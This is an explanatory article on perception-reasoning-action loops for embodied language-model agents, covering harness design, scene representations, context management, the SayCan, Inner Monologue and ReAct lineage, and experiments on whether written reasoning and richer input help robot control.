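# Perception-Reasoning-Action Loops for Embodied Language-Model Agents

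## What is a perception-reasoning-action loop, and where did it come from?

A perception-reasoning-action loop is a way to control a robot or simulated body with a language model. Software sends the model pictures from the body's cameras and a list of nearby objects. The model writes a sentence or two about what to do next, followed by a command such as "pick up the cup". The software carries out the command, then sends new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or time runs out.

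A typical task for such a system is setting a dining table for three people in three minutes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* to illustrate how a language model can control a virtual person in a simulated home. Their version of the loop has very few added components, which makes it a good example to examine in detail.

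### The parts of the system

The model here is a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. According to *VISOR* (2026), a paper on testing robots, such a model often consists of an image encoder, a large language model and a lightweight adapter between them. It outputs text, which can't move anything by itself, so the model becomes an embodied agent only when someone connects it to a body that has sensors and can act. Zhang and colleagues did this for 17 models by adding the same perception and action modules to each, without retraining any.

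Engineers call the connecting software a harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as everything around the model that determines what the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run may stop. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) define a robot agent as a pair (F, H), where F is the model and H is the harness. H contains a prompt describing the robot and the rules, an interface that fixes which sensor readings reach the model, and a set of tools with the code that executes each one. A success rate therefore measures the model and harness together. The same model may do better or worse with a different prompt or different cameras, so anyone comparing models has to keep H the same. *VABench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial skills, does this by running every model through one shared harness.

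The body can be a physical robot or a figure in a simulator. A simulator is a program that draws a scene, keeps track of its objects and computes what happens when the body touches them. Simulators trade speed against physical accuracy. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Habitat, which renders thousands of frames per second but simplifies contact between objects, with Isaac Sim, which models contact more faithfully but needs much more computation. Zhang and colleagues built their simulated home on Unreal Engine 5, a video-game engine. Because a simulator stores the position and type of every object, it can give a language model an exact list, which a robot in a real kitchen has to work out from its cameras.

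A command like "pick up the cup" still has to be turned into joint movements, and the component that does this is the policy. In reinforcement learning, however, a policy is any rule that maps observations to actions, and Zhang and colleagues use the usual symbol for it, π_θ, for the language model itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, reserve "policy" for the low-level controllers that the model's commands trigger. That sense is more useful here because it distinguishes the controllers from the language model.

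Some policies are hand-written motion routines. Others are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. To make one, researchers take a pretrained vision-language model and train it further on robot data until it outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, name Google's RT-2 as the first; it expressed robot movements as text tokens. A VLA typically receives camera images, an instruction and the current state of the robot's joints, and returns a short run of upcoming movements. It can then look again and produce more, so it has a fast loop of its own. When a language model sits on top, the combined system factors into two parts:

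π_low(movements | images, joint state, z) × π_high(z | images so far, instruction)

Here z is whatever the upper model passes to the lower one, such as text like "pick up the cup" or a path drawn on the image. The perception-reasoning-action loop is normally the upper part.

### Why look again after every action?

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the stop. The simplest way to run an episode is open-loop control, in which the model makes a complete plan at the start and the agent executes it without checking anything. In closed-loop control, the agent chooses each action after receiving the result of the previous one.

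Wang and colleagues use arithmetic to show why this matters. If a task takes n actions and action i succeeds with probability p_i, an unchecked plan succeeds with probability p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n. At 85% per action, a ten-action plan succeeds about 20% of the time. If the agent notices every failure and can retry each failed action once, each action succeeds with probability 1 − 0.15², or 97.75%. The ten-action task then succeeds about 80% of the time, even though each attempt still has an 85% chance of success.

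The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the agent never misjudges an outcome and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Wang and colleagues point out that repeating the same movement may fail again. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the benefit of changing the plan after looking again, for instance when the agent finds that a door that used to be open is now closed.

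### The loop in symbols

Zhang and colleagues define the loop with a few symbols. The goal g is the instruction in ordinary language, which stays the same for the whole episode. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, made up of I_t and Σ_t. I_t is three colour images joined side by side (45° to the left, straight ahead, 45° to the right). Σ_t is a scene description in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and lists each object's unique identifier, name, colour, position and type.

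The model takes g and o_t and produces a pair (r_t, a_t). The reasoning trace r_t is ordinary language, and the API call a_t is a function name plus its arguments. The simulator executes a_t and returns the next observation, o_(t+1). No software executes r_t, so it can affect the simulated home only through what the model writes afterwards, starting with a_t.

One pass through the loop has five stages:

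1. Perception. The harness fetches the three images and the object list from the simulator.
2. Packaging. It turns the images, the list and the goal into one structured prompt. The system prompt also contains the full catalogue of functions, with the arguments, preconditions and effects of each.
3. Reasoning and decision. The model returns r_t and a_t.
4. Execution. The harness passes a_t to the simulator. The call may be an atomic action such as `MoveForward()`, or a macro-action such as `MoveandPickUp(object)`, which the system either runs directly or expands into smaller commands.
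5. Looping and logging. The harness collects o_(t+1), saves the record (o_t, r_t, a_t, o_(t+1)) and starts again.

Wang and colleagues print the central loop of Thea, a harness they ran on three robot platforms, in about twenty lines of code. The loop gathers the context, calls the model, executes one tool call, appends the result, and repeats. The only real difference in control flow from the simulated home is that Thea stops when the model replies without calling a tool, whereas the model in the simulated home has to call a function that ends the task.

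Read literally, the notation makes a_t depend only on the goal and the current observation, so an agent that had just straightened a cup would have no record of it beyond what the new images show. In the EBench study, Yao and colleagues include the history in the definition, so their agent chooses a_t from (o_1, a_1, …, o_t), everything observed and done so far in the episode. Zhang and colleagues added no memory module because they wanted to measure the models on their own, so their agents can carry information forward only through the conversation itself.

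### Setting the table, step by step

In the example, the agent must tidy a table for three people within three minutes. The goal includes the table's identifier, `BP_DiningTable_06_C_0`. The system prompt gives the model the role of a young girl in the home (the tasks come from studies of early childhood) and instructs it to act step by step until everything is done and to output a JSON array of (r_t, a_t). The exchange follows, with the reasoning traces paraphrased.

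| Step | What enters the model | Reasoning trace r_t | API call a_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rules, function catalogue, goal, o_0; the hand is empty | Tidying the table requires standing next to it and facing it | `MovetoObject(BP_DiningTable_06_C_0)` |
| 1 | o_1; the hand is empty | Three teacups stand on the table in some disorder; a neat arrangement would set it for three | `MoveandPickUp(BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3C, which_hand=0)` |
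| … | … | … | … |
| T | o_T; the hand is empty | All the teacups are in order, so the table is tidy | `finish_task()` |

Zhang and colleagues leave out the middle steps, which would presumably alternate between putting down and picking up cups. The printed steps show how the work is divided between the model and the simulator. The model copies an identifier into a function call, without giving a direction or distance, and the simulator works out how to walk there and close the hand. The goal doesn't mention cups. In r_1, the model turned "prepare it for three people" into "arrange these three cups", and by the last step it judges success by that reading. If the person giving the instruction had wanted plates and cutlery, which never come up, nothing in these steps would have revealed the mistake.

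The messages to the model are also sparse. Each one, as printed, contains a new observation and a line about what the hand is holding, but not whether the last call worked or how much time is left. After `MoveandPickUp`, the model has to infer success from the hand line or the pictures.

Calling `finish_task()` ends the episode, whatever state the table is in, as does running out of time. An automatic scorer or a human expert then judges how sensible and neat the layout is. Across all eight kinds of task in the study, the best of the 2025 models averaged only 24.53 out of 100.

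### Where the loop came from

Researchers put together the components of the loop over about ten months in 2022. In January 2022, *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* showed that language models could write sensible plans for household tasks without extra training, but that these plans were inadequate when applied naively in an embodied environment. The model had no information about the particular room or body.

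In April Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, offered a remedy called SayCan. They gave a wheeled robot with one arm, working in an office kitchen, a fixed library of trained skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge". The language model did not get to write freely. Instead, SayCan scored every label in the library twice:

- p(label | instruction) is the probability the language model assigns to that label as the next line of the plan.
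- p(success | state, label) comes from a value function, a separate network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate whether the skill would succeed from the current camera view.

SayCan multiplied the language model's score for each skill by the value function's score, ran the skill with the highest product, appended its label to the prompt, and repeated the process until "done" scored highest. In a made-up example, the language model might assign 0.6 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge" after a spill. If no sponge is in view, the value functions might return 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

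Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a valid sequence of skills 84% of the time, compared with 67% when the researchers removed the second factor, the value functions. The robot completed 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real kitchen.

SayCan did not tell its language model whether a skill had worked. It added the label of each chosen skill to the prompt regardless of the outcome, so the text was the same whether the robot was holding the sponge or had dropped it. The system was not entirely open loop, since its value functions read a new image at every step. But that information affected only the ranking of skills and never reached the language model as words. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that if a skill failed or the scene changed, the necessary feedback might not be available.

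Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) filled this gap in July with *Inner Monologue*, which wrote several kinds of feedback into the prompt. A success detector could add the line "[success: no]" after a failed grasp, and an object recogniser could list what was in view. In one variant the model could also ask a person a question and read the answer. One worked example in the prompts includes two moves that a plan written at the start could not have contained. A robot arm has to move three blocks to a corner. It tries to move the yellow one, but the next progress line still lists only the cyan block as done, so it tries yellow again. A little later the cyan block is no longer listed, evidently because it was knocked away, and the arm goes back for it.

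When people deliberately made skills fail in the kitchen, SayCan completed none of the tasks that combined driving and grasping. With success and object feedback, the completion rate was 75%. Across all 120 kitchen evaluations, with and without this interference, the rate rose from 30.8% to 60.4%. Individual cells of that comparison can rest on only a few runs. A human observer also supplied the object lists in the kitchen, so the result shows the benefit of accurate feedback, not whether a 2022 camera could have provided it. Huang and colleagues also saw the model sometimes ignore the feedback and propose using objects that were not there.

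*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added written reasoning in October. (This is a different Yao from the EBench study.) It lets the agent choose from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions the agent can take and L is the set of all possible pieces of text. Choosing from L produces a "thought", which doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but is added to the context the model uses to make its next choice. In a thought, the model can break a goal into parts, note which part is finished, or work out that a desk lamp is likely to be on a desk.

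Inner Monologue also had "robot thought" lines, but Yao and colleagues objected that these only restated the scene and what remained to be done. In their ReAct test, a household game played entirely in text, allowing any kind of reasoning worked better. The model chose when to think in that game, and each thought took up a turn by itself. Zhang and colleagues tightened this format for the simulated home by requiring one reasoning trace with every call.

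The table-setting agent's fixed menu of feasible actions comes from the line of work around SayCan. Feeding each result back to the model comes from Inner Monologue, and r_t comes from ReAct. The agent does not use SayCan's value functions. Instead, the function catalogue lists preconditions, and the model has to judge from the images and the object list whether they hold.

Later systems have kept the cycle but changed what goes into the calls. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, run it on a mobile robot arm and a farm robot. A single tool, `act`, covers everything from driving to speaking and returns a short text such as "success" or an error message. They describe their reasoning channel as the same mechanism as Inner Monologue, and note that newer models are already trained to keep calling tools until a task is complete.

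SayCan was also designed on the assumption that a language model could not move an arm itself, which no longer holds. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify the positions a gripper should move through. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it pauses for seconds at a time before each movement. In the EBench study, Astra worked within the perception-reasoning-action loop, taking in camera views and producing a short stated reason and a set of target positions. There was no trained policy underneath, and the harness only filled in the motion between positions.

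## What does the agent see and read at each step?

At each step of the table-setting example, Zhang and colleagues give the model the three joined camera views and the JSON list of objects. The views would meet edge to edge if each covered exactly 45 degrees, but wider views overlap, so a cup near a seam can appear twice. Nothing behind the virtual girl appears until the model turns her around.

The list has one entry per object, so the number of cups is clear. Part of it might look like the example below, where the first two identifiers come from the study and the other values are illustrative. Positions are in centimetres.

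```json
[
  {"object_id": "BP_DiningTable_06_C_0", "name": "dining table",
   "color": "brown", "position": [220, 340, 0], "type": "furniture"},
  {"object_id": "BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3C", "name": "teacup",
   "color": "white", "position": [190, 325, 75], "type": "cup"},
  {"object_id": "BP_Cup_Mug_X1", "name": "teacup",
   "color": "white", "position": [198, 331, 75], "type": "cup"},
  {"object_id": "BP_Cup_Mug_X2", "name": "teacup",
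   "color": "white", "position": [250, 360, 75], "type": "cup"}
]
```

A model can infer a lot from these numbers alone. Two of the cups are 10 cm apart and the third is about 60 cm from its nearest neighbour, so they are not laid out for three people. But there is no field for orientation, so only the picture can show that a cup is lying on its side. There is also no field recording that the cups are on the table, so the model has to infer this from their heights or from the picture.

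The identifier lets the model act on one particular cup. "Pick up the white teacup" could mean any of the three, but the simulator can match the identifier in `MoveandPickUp(BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3C, which_hand=0)` to one object with one position. The model still has to choose the right identifier. If it notices in the picture that the leftmost cup is out of line, it has to use position to find that cup's entry in the list, because all three are white teacups.

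### Exact lists and estimated ones

The list in the simulated home is exact because it comes straight from the simulator, but a physical robot has to estimate its own. A vision model first finds the cup in the camera image and marks its pixels. A depth camera then gives the distance d from the camera to each marked point, measured straight ahead. For a pixel in column u and row v, the position relative to the camera is

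x = (u − c_x) · d / f_x,  y = (v − c_y) · d / f_y,  z = d

where (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image and f_x and f_y are the camera's focal lengths in pixels. Software then uses the camera's own position and direction to convert (x, y, z) into room coordinates. The same calculation appears in a robot program that a language model wrote for Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, a framework for testing models that control robots by writing Python code.

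Each stage can go wrong. The vision model may miss the cup or mistake a bowl for it, and an error in the camera's estimated position shifts every object the agent sees. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a camera position error of more than 5 cm, about half the width of a mug, on a two-armed mobile robot. Adding a second tracking device reduced the error to below 1 cm.

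Mi and colleagues argue that agents trained on exact object lists can do worse when they have to work without them. Their system, REAL, therefore withholds such lists even in simulation. At the start of a task, the model gets only the identifiers and types of the furniture, such as `table_2`, which a robot could have from an earlier scan of the rooms. To find a cup, it calls `nav_to` to reach a table, `walk_around` to look at it from several sides, `show_object_by_category` to detect the cups in view, and `gaze_at` to approach one and centre it in the camera.

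REAL's harness draws a marker with an ID on each detected object in the image. The model passes that ID to `pick`, so it doesn't have to match a cup in the picture to a string in a separate list. The model can still choose the wrong marker. Mi and colleagues reviewed 100 episodes by hand and found that 25 of the 53 failures happened because the model confused one object with another. Many of their tasks deliberately include lookalike objects.

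### A list that records how far to trust it

Thea, the harness that Wang and colleagues ran on three robots, keeps its estimates in a scene graph that persists from step to step. Their example record, for a cup, contains a number (2), a label ("cup"), a centre point, a size of roughly 10 × 13 × 10 cm, a confidence of 1.0, the time the robot last saw the cup, and a link to a stored photograph. The harness combines the label and number into `cup_2`, which the model uses to refer to the cup in calls. Links between records show that one object is on, inside or near another, or that the robot is holding an object.

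The confidence and last-seen fields are unnecessary in an exact list, but they are useful to a robot that has been away in the kitchen for two minutes. Its graph still places the cup on the dining table, and the model can use the last-seen time to judge whether to rely on that or look again.

The graph changes when new camera and depth images refresh the objects in view and when the robot's actions change where objects should be. After the robot tries to pick up a cup, the harness waits for a separate check to confirm that the grasp worked before recording the cup as held and no longer on the table. Otherwise, a failed grasp would leave the graph showing the cup in the robot's hand when it is still on the table.

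The model doesn't read the whole graph. Before each decision the harness writes a short summary, which Wang and colleagues call the scene graph brief. Adapted to the dining table, it might read:

```text
Robot: at (1.20, 2.90), gripper empty
table_1 at (2.20, 3.40, 0.40); confidence 0.98; seen 2 s ago
cup_2   at (1.90, 3.25, 0.78); confidence 0.95; seen 2 s ago
cup_3   at (1.98, 3.31, 0.78); confidence 0.61; seen 95 s ago
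```

The brief lists every object but omits its colour. Each object's size, links and photograph stay in the graph, where the model can request them with a tool call. If the user asks for the red cup and the brief lists three cups, the model calls `get_image` to see the stored pictures of the candidates. Wang and colleagues accept these omissions because a missing detail leads to an extra query rather than a failure. But the model gets one call per turn and each query covers one object, so checking three cups can take three turns, which might be too long for a child's three-minute task.

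The graph's positions are coarse, and the software sometimes fails to recognise an object it has seen before. If it recorded one cup twice, an agent setting a table for three could stop after placing two cups. The system prompt therefore tells the model to use the brief for identity and rough location, and the latest camera image for alignment. If an object isn't in the graph, the model is supposed to search for it before concluding that it's absent.

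### What stays in the context

The model's context is everything it reads for one decision. In Thea, Wang and colleagues divide the context by how long each item stays valid.

| Lifetime | What it contains | What the harness does with it | At the dining table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | System prompt, lessons from earlier sessions, description of the robot's body, tool definitions | Loads it at the start and keeps it | How `pick_up` works and when it tends to fail |
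| Refreshed | Scene graph brief, latest camera images, distances to nearby obstacles | Replaces it before every decision | Where the three cups are now |
| Accumulated | User instructions, notes on the task, the model's earlier responses, tool results | Lets it grow, and summarises the oldest part when the context window is nearly full | "`cup_2` placed at the left-hand seat" |

Camera images go in the refreshed part because they soon go out of date. An image from step 3 may show a cup that has since been moved, and a model given both that image and the one from step 9 has to work out which is current.

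The simplest alternative is to keep every image in the conversation. How much the model then has to read depends mainly on the length of the task. Suppose each step adds v tokens of image and w tokens of text, where tokens are the small units into which a model divides its input. If the harness keeps everything, then besides the resident part, the model reads about t(v + w) tokens at step t and (v + w) · T(T + 1)/2 over an episode of T steps. If it keeps only the latest image and a summary of s tokens, the model reads v + s tokens at each step and T(v + s) in total.

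With round figures of v = 1,000, w = 100 and s = 300, an agent that keeps everything reads about 1.4 million tokens over 50 steps, while one that keeps a summary reads 65,000. Over 12 steps, the totals are about 86,000 and 16,000. Caching can reduce the computation needed to reread old input, but the tokens still occupy the context window and the computer's memory. At 150 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure for a model with eight billion parameters, the 55,000 tokens at step 50 take up about 8 gigabytes, compared with about 0.2 gigabytes for the 1,300 tokens in the summary design. This difference matters if the model has to run on the robot itself.

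REAL takes the cheaper course, partly for this reason and partly because Mi and colleagues expected long histories to confuse the model about what had happened when. At step t its model reads

x_t = (task, tool definitions, current observation, previous call, h_(t−1))

where h_(t−1) is the model's own note from the step before. The note has one field for the outcomes that the tools have confirmed so far and another for the current phase of the task. The model rewrites it at every step, along with its reasoning and its next call. Thea falls somewhere in between, since it replaces old pictures but keeps the text record until space runs short.

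A summary saves tokens by discarding information, but the model must select what to keep before it is clear what later steps will require. If the note reads "two cups placed" and omits which seats they went to, the next image may not show both cups. When preparing the training data, Mi and colleagues used a script to check each note against what had happened in the simulator. In use, the model carries its own notes forward, so an omission at step 4 can still cause an error at step 12. Mi and colleagues attributed 9 of the 53 failures to lost memory. Thea partly protects against this by storing a photograph of each object in the scene graph, which the model can retrieve after the original image has left the context.

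A model can also overlook something that is still in its context, so those nine failures don't show that REAL should have kept every picture. Wang and colleagues cite robot manipulation experiments in which models relied far more on the recent past than on a long history. These results support dropping old images when the current scene shows most of what the agent needs, but they offer weaker support when the agent has to remember something it saw in another room.

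### Does richer input help?

One way to find out is to give the agent more information while keeping the task the same. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 307 tasks, such as finding a person, getting instructions from them and reporting to someone else, in simulated indoor and outdoor scenes. The agent can make up to 100 decisions per task. By default, it has to discover most of the scene for itself. In the richer version, it receives a full semantic map with named places at the start.

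With the map, GPT-6-Sol's success rate rose from 52.77% to 72.96%, a gain of 62 tasks, and its average number of decisions fell from about 54 to 35. The weaker GPT-6-Luna rose from 14.01% to 19.22%. Higher image resolution did not produce a similar gain. The best and worst resolutions differed by fewer than ten tasks for both models, and GPT-6-Sol completed 55.05% of tasks at 320 × 240 pixels, 52.77% at 480 × 360 and 54.40% at 1080 × 640. The map gave the agent facts it would otherwise have had to find and remember, while most of the extra pixels presumably showed things it could already make out.

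Adding images can even do harm. In CaP-X, the model writes a Python program, the environment runs it to the end, and the model reads the result and writes another. Fu and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback between programs:

- text only, meaning whatever the program printed and any error messages
- the same text plus the current camera image
- the same text plus a written description of the scene from a separate vision-language model, which at later turns reported what had changed since the previous image and whether the task was complete

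Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials per task in each condition. Adding the raw image lowered the success rate below that of text alone, while the written description raised it well above both. They suspect that models have trouble combining program code with pictures of a robot carrying it out because the two rarely appear together in training data.

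The result is less strange than it sounds because the text-only agents could still get visual information through their programs, which could call object detectors and print the output. For instance, a program could check a stack by comparing the heights of two cubes. The raw image was therefore provided in addition to measurements that the model could already request.

The comparison also changes more than the format. A second model, which has been told the task, writes the description and includes a judgement on whether the task is finished. Some of the gain may come from that judgement. The description can also include part of the plan. In one trial the instruction was to put a blue cube on a yellow one, but the blue cube was at the bottom of a stack, under the yellow cube and then a green one. The description identified the obstruction and included a suggestion to take the stack apart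 first.

### The Lockbox study

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. A robot arm faced a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts on a wooden board. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent had to discover these dependencies and move one particular part within 20 steps. At each step, OpenAI's o1 model chose a part, the arm tried to move it and then withdrew, and the model received a new observation from the same viewpoint.

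The agent received a colour image, a colour image with depth, or a perfectly accurate text description of each part's position. Zenkri and Brock ran ten trials with each form and describe performance as best with colour images alone and worst with text. The ranking reflects speed, since the agent opened the box in 80% of trials with every form but took 11 steps to reach that rate with colour images alone and 15 with text. A hand-written strategy modelled on how people explore such puzzles reached 80% within nine steps and eventually succeeded every time.

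The images could have helped by showing something about the mechanism that the text left out, but the model often misread them. It was wrong about the result of its last action 21.7% of the time with plain images and 26.8% with depth added. Even with perfect text, it was wrong 4.9% of the time, reporting changes that contradicted what it had just been given. Zenkri and Brock wondered whether the mistakes themselves were helping.

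They tested this in a text-only simulation of the lockbox that reported the wrong outcome of an action with a set probability, from 0% to 60% in steps of 10 percentage points. They ran 30 trials at each level, using GPT-4o because o1 would have cost too much. With accurate reports, the model succeeded 23.3% of the time. Success peaked at roughly 66%, about 2.85 times that rate, when 40% of the reports were false, and fell again at higher levels.

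A yes-or-no report that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most about 0.03 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a reliable one. So the agent did best when the reports contained almost no information about what its last action had done, which suggests that it wasn't making good use of accurate reports.

The likely reason is repetition. When a part does not move, the next accurate observation is identical to the last, and the model tends to repeat itself. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. With accurate reports, the probability of looping was about 80%. It was about 26% lower when 40% of reports were false, and more looping was associated with less success (a correlation of −0.69). A false report changes the next prompt, which can break the loop. The simulation used a different model and no images, so Zenkri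 and Brock treat this as a plausible but undemonstrated explanation of the robot results. They also note that both models are now out of date.

The lockbox and CaP-X results conflict less than they appear to. In CaP-X, Fu and colleagues added images to text that the model already had, and measured success over hundreds of trials. In the lockbox study, Zenkri and Brock replaced the text with images, and found a difference of four steps across ten trials per condition. Both results are also consistent with models reading images unreliably, which is a handicap in most tasks but may have broken the agent out of a repetitive loop in the lockbox.

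Another comparison in CaP-X conflicts more sharply with the lockbox results. Fu and colleagues gave programs either exact object positions from the simulator or estimates from camera data. Exact positions produced more successes, whereas exact data led to the slowest runs in the lockbox. But each CaP-X program in this comparison ran only once, so the model had no chance to get stuck repeating itself. The tasks also need different information. An arm can't grasp a cube without knowing where it is, but even a perfect description of the lockbox leaves out which part is blocking which.

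None of this justifies feeding a robot false data. The map experiment shows that accurate information can help a great deal over dozens of decisions when the agent would otherwise lack it. If identical observations keep an agent looping, the harness can vary them truthfully with a line such as "the left slider did not move, for the third time."

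## What does the written reasoning contribute?

No software executes a reasoning trace, but it can still affect the call that follows, because a language model's next word depends on all the text already in its context. With r_t for the trace, a_t for the call, o_t for the observation and g for the goal, the probability of a response splits into two factors:

π(r_t, a_t | o_t, g) = π(r_t | o_t, g) × π(a_t | r_t, o_t, g)

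The trace influences the call through the second factor. But that factor also depends on the observation and the goal, so the model could write a sensible trace and then make the same call it would have made without it. The design of the loop doesn't rule this out, so researchers have had to test for it.

### What a trace can do

A trace can serve at least four purposes, and the table-setting traces that Zhang and colleagues print illustrate three of them. No call fails in their printed steps, so the line about failure below is invented.

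| Job | Line from the table-setting example | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Split the goal into subgoals | Three teacups stand on the table in some disorder; a neat arrangement would set it for three | A vague goal becomes three cups to move |
| Choose the next call | Tidying the table requires standing next to it and facing it | `MovetoObject(BP_DiningTable_06_C_0)` |
| Interpret a failure | My hand is still empty, so the pick-up failed; I may be too far away | The agent moves closer before trying again |
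| Record progress | All the teacups are in order, so the table is tidy | `finish_task()` |

Recording progress matters most in a harness like REAL's, which discards old observations. Interpreting failures can also help an agent on its next attempt. In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent that wrote reflections on its failed attempts before retrying completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 rounds. Allowing retries makes this a much easier test than requiring success on the first attempt.

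### ReAct's test in a household game

ReAct (2022) let a model mix free-form thoughts with actions and included a controlled test of whether the thoughts helped. The test used ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent types commands such as `take bowl 1 from cabinet 4` and reads the replies. The game has six kinds of task, such as heating food and then putting it somewhere, and a home can have more than 50 places to search.

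For each kind of task, Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games with thoughts. They showed the model two at a time as examples, which gave six possible prompts. A comparison agent called Act got the same examples with the thoughts deleted. Both agents ran on PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and played 134 games outside the training set.

The best prompt solved 71% of the games with thoughts and 45% without them. Even the worst prompt with thoughts solved 48%, and the average was 57%. Act, the agent without thoughts, often failed to break a goal into parts or lost track of the state of the room. In one game it kept issuing useless commands because it failed to track that the sink held no pepper shaker.

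The benefit of written thoughts varied a lot by task. With the best prompt for each type of task, thoughts raised success on heating tasks from 74% to 96%, but success on putting away two objects was 41% either way. Weighting these results by the number of games of each type gives overall success rates of about 76% with thoughts and 64% without. This 12-point gap is less than half the 26-point gap in the headline comparison, which suggests that thoughts helped partly by making the agent less sensitive to a poor choice of examples in the prompt.

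Yao and colleagues also rewrote the thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue, so that they only restated the situation and what remained to be done. The agent solved 53% of games with the best of these prompts and 48% on average. It often failed to identify when a subgoal was complete or where an item was likely to be. On cleaning tasks, however, it solved 68% of games, compared with 58% for ReAct. The experiment compares two styles of thought in a text game and doesn't test the feedback that the original Inner Monologue robots received.

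### The brittleness objection

In ReAct's prompts, both examples always showed the same kind of task as the one the agent had to solve. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that ReAct succeeded because of this resemblance, not because it interleaved thoughts with actions. They ran ALFWorld with four newer models and changed only the examples. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60 to save money. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

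| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced with a placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Subtasks within thoughts in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
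| One example from another kind of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another kind of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The placebo was a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task. It made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models, and GPT-4 solved eight more games with it. Every model did far worse when given examples of another kind of task, although the tasks share most of their actions. Verma and colleagues also showed GPT-3.5 Instruct how to put one object away and asked it to put away two. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, which suggests that an agent shown how to handle one object may not learn to handle several.

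These results damage the idea that ReAct gave models a general ability to plan, but they are weaker evidence about whether thoughts helped at all. ReAct and Act had the same examples, so the examples' resemblance to the test task can't by itself explain why ReAct did better. Verma and colleagues' tables include no version without thoughts, so they don't measure that difference again. The model also still reasons in writing when every thought is moved to the start. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models under standard ReAct, lost almost half its successes when the placebo replaced real thoughts.

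Success rates in this game also vary widely between studies. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) mentions difficulty reproducing ReAct's original results. *ReSpAct* (2024) reports an average of 79.4% for ReAct with GPT-4o, more than three times what Verma and colleagues got from GPT-4.

### What later tests found

The content of the thoughts mattered in at least one later comparison. *ReflAct* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and varied what the agent had to write before acting. The agent did worse than with ReAct when it only stated the current situation or the goal, but better when it considered the situation in relation to the goal. These versions should have performed about the same if any filler text were as good as a real thought.

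A more serious problem is that ALFWorld may not require much reasoning. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) solved all 134 games with a script that contains no language model. The script ranks places by how often the target object appeared there in the training games and searches them in that order. When it finds the object, it follows a fixed routine for that kind of task, such as take, clean and place. It needs 9.7 steps on average.

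ReAct's comparison still holds, since PaLM solved more games when it wrote thoughts. But those thoughts may have supplied little more than a sensible search order and a list of subgoals, both of which could be stored in a lookup table. The result therefore doesn't show that written reasoning helps as much in a home where cups slip or people move things.

A high score in ALFWorld also doesn't show that an agent can interpret failures. Chen and Chen examined a seven-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on the game by reinforcement learning. It solved 91.8% of games normally and 74.6% when every observation was blank. It could solve games without observations partly because its prompt listed the permitted commands, and `take bowl 1 from cabinet 4` appears only if the bowl is there.

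Chen and Chen then made 30% of manipulations fail silently. The trained agent repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases and usually discovered the problem later, when its next command was impossible. The script did worse at first, falling to 33.6%, because it never checked its results. Adding one rule, to repeat any action that got the reply "Nothing happens", brought it back to 100%.

### When models began to reason internally

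PaLM wrote thoughts because the examples in its prompt contained them. Newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, produce hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, without such examples. An agent built on one can therefore reason twice at each step, first at length internally and then in the short trace r_t that the harness requests with the call. The model may already have settled on the call by the time it writes r_t, so deleting r_t no longer removes the reasoning. Recent experiments instead vary how much the model is allowed to think.

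*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) varied how much a model reasoned while controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The model sent walking and turning commands to a trained controller, which moved the legs. The score, from 0 to 100, combined eleven tasks, including mazes, searches and returning home from memory. The settings included no reasoning, a budget of 20,000 tokens, and "adaptive" modes in which the model decides how much to think.

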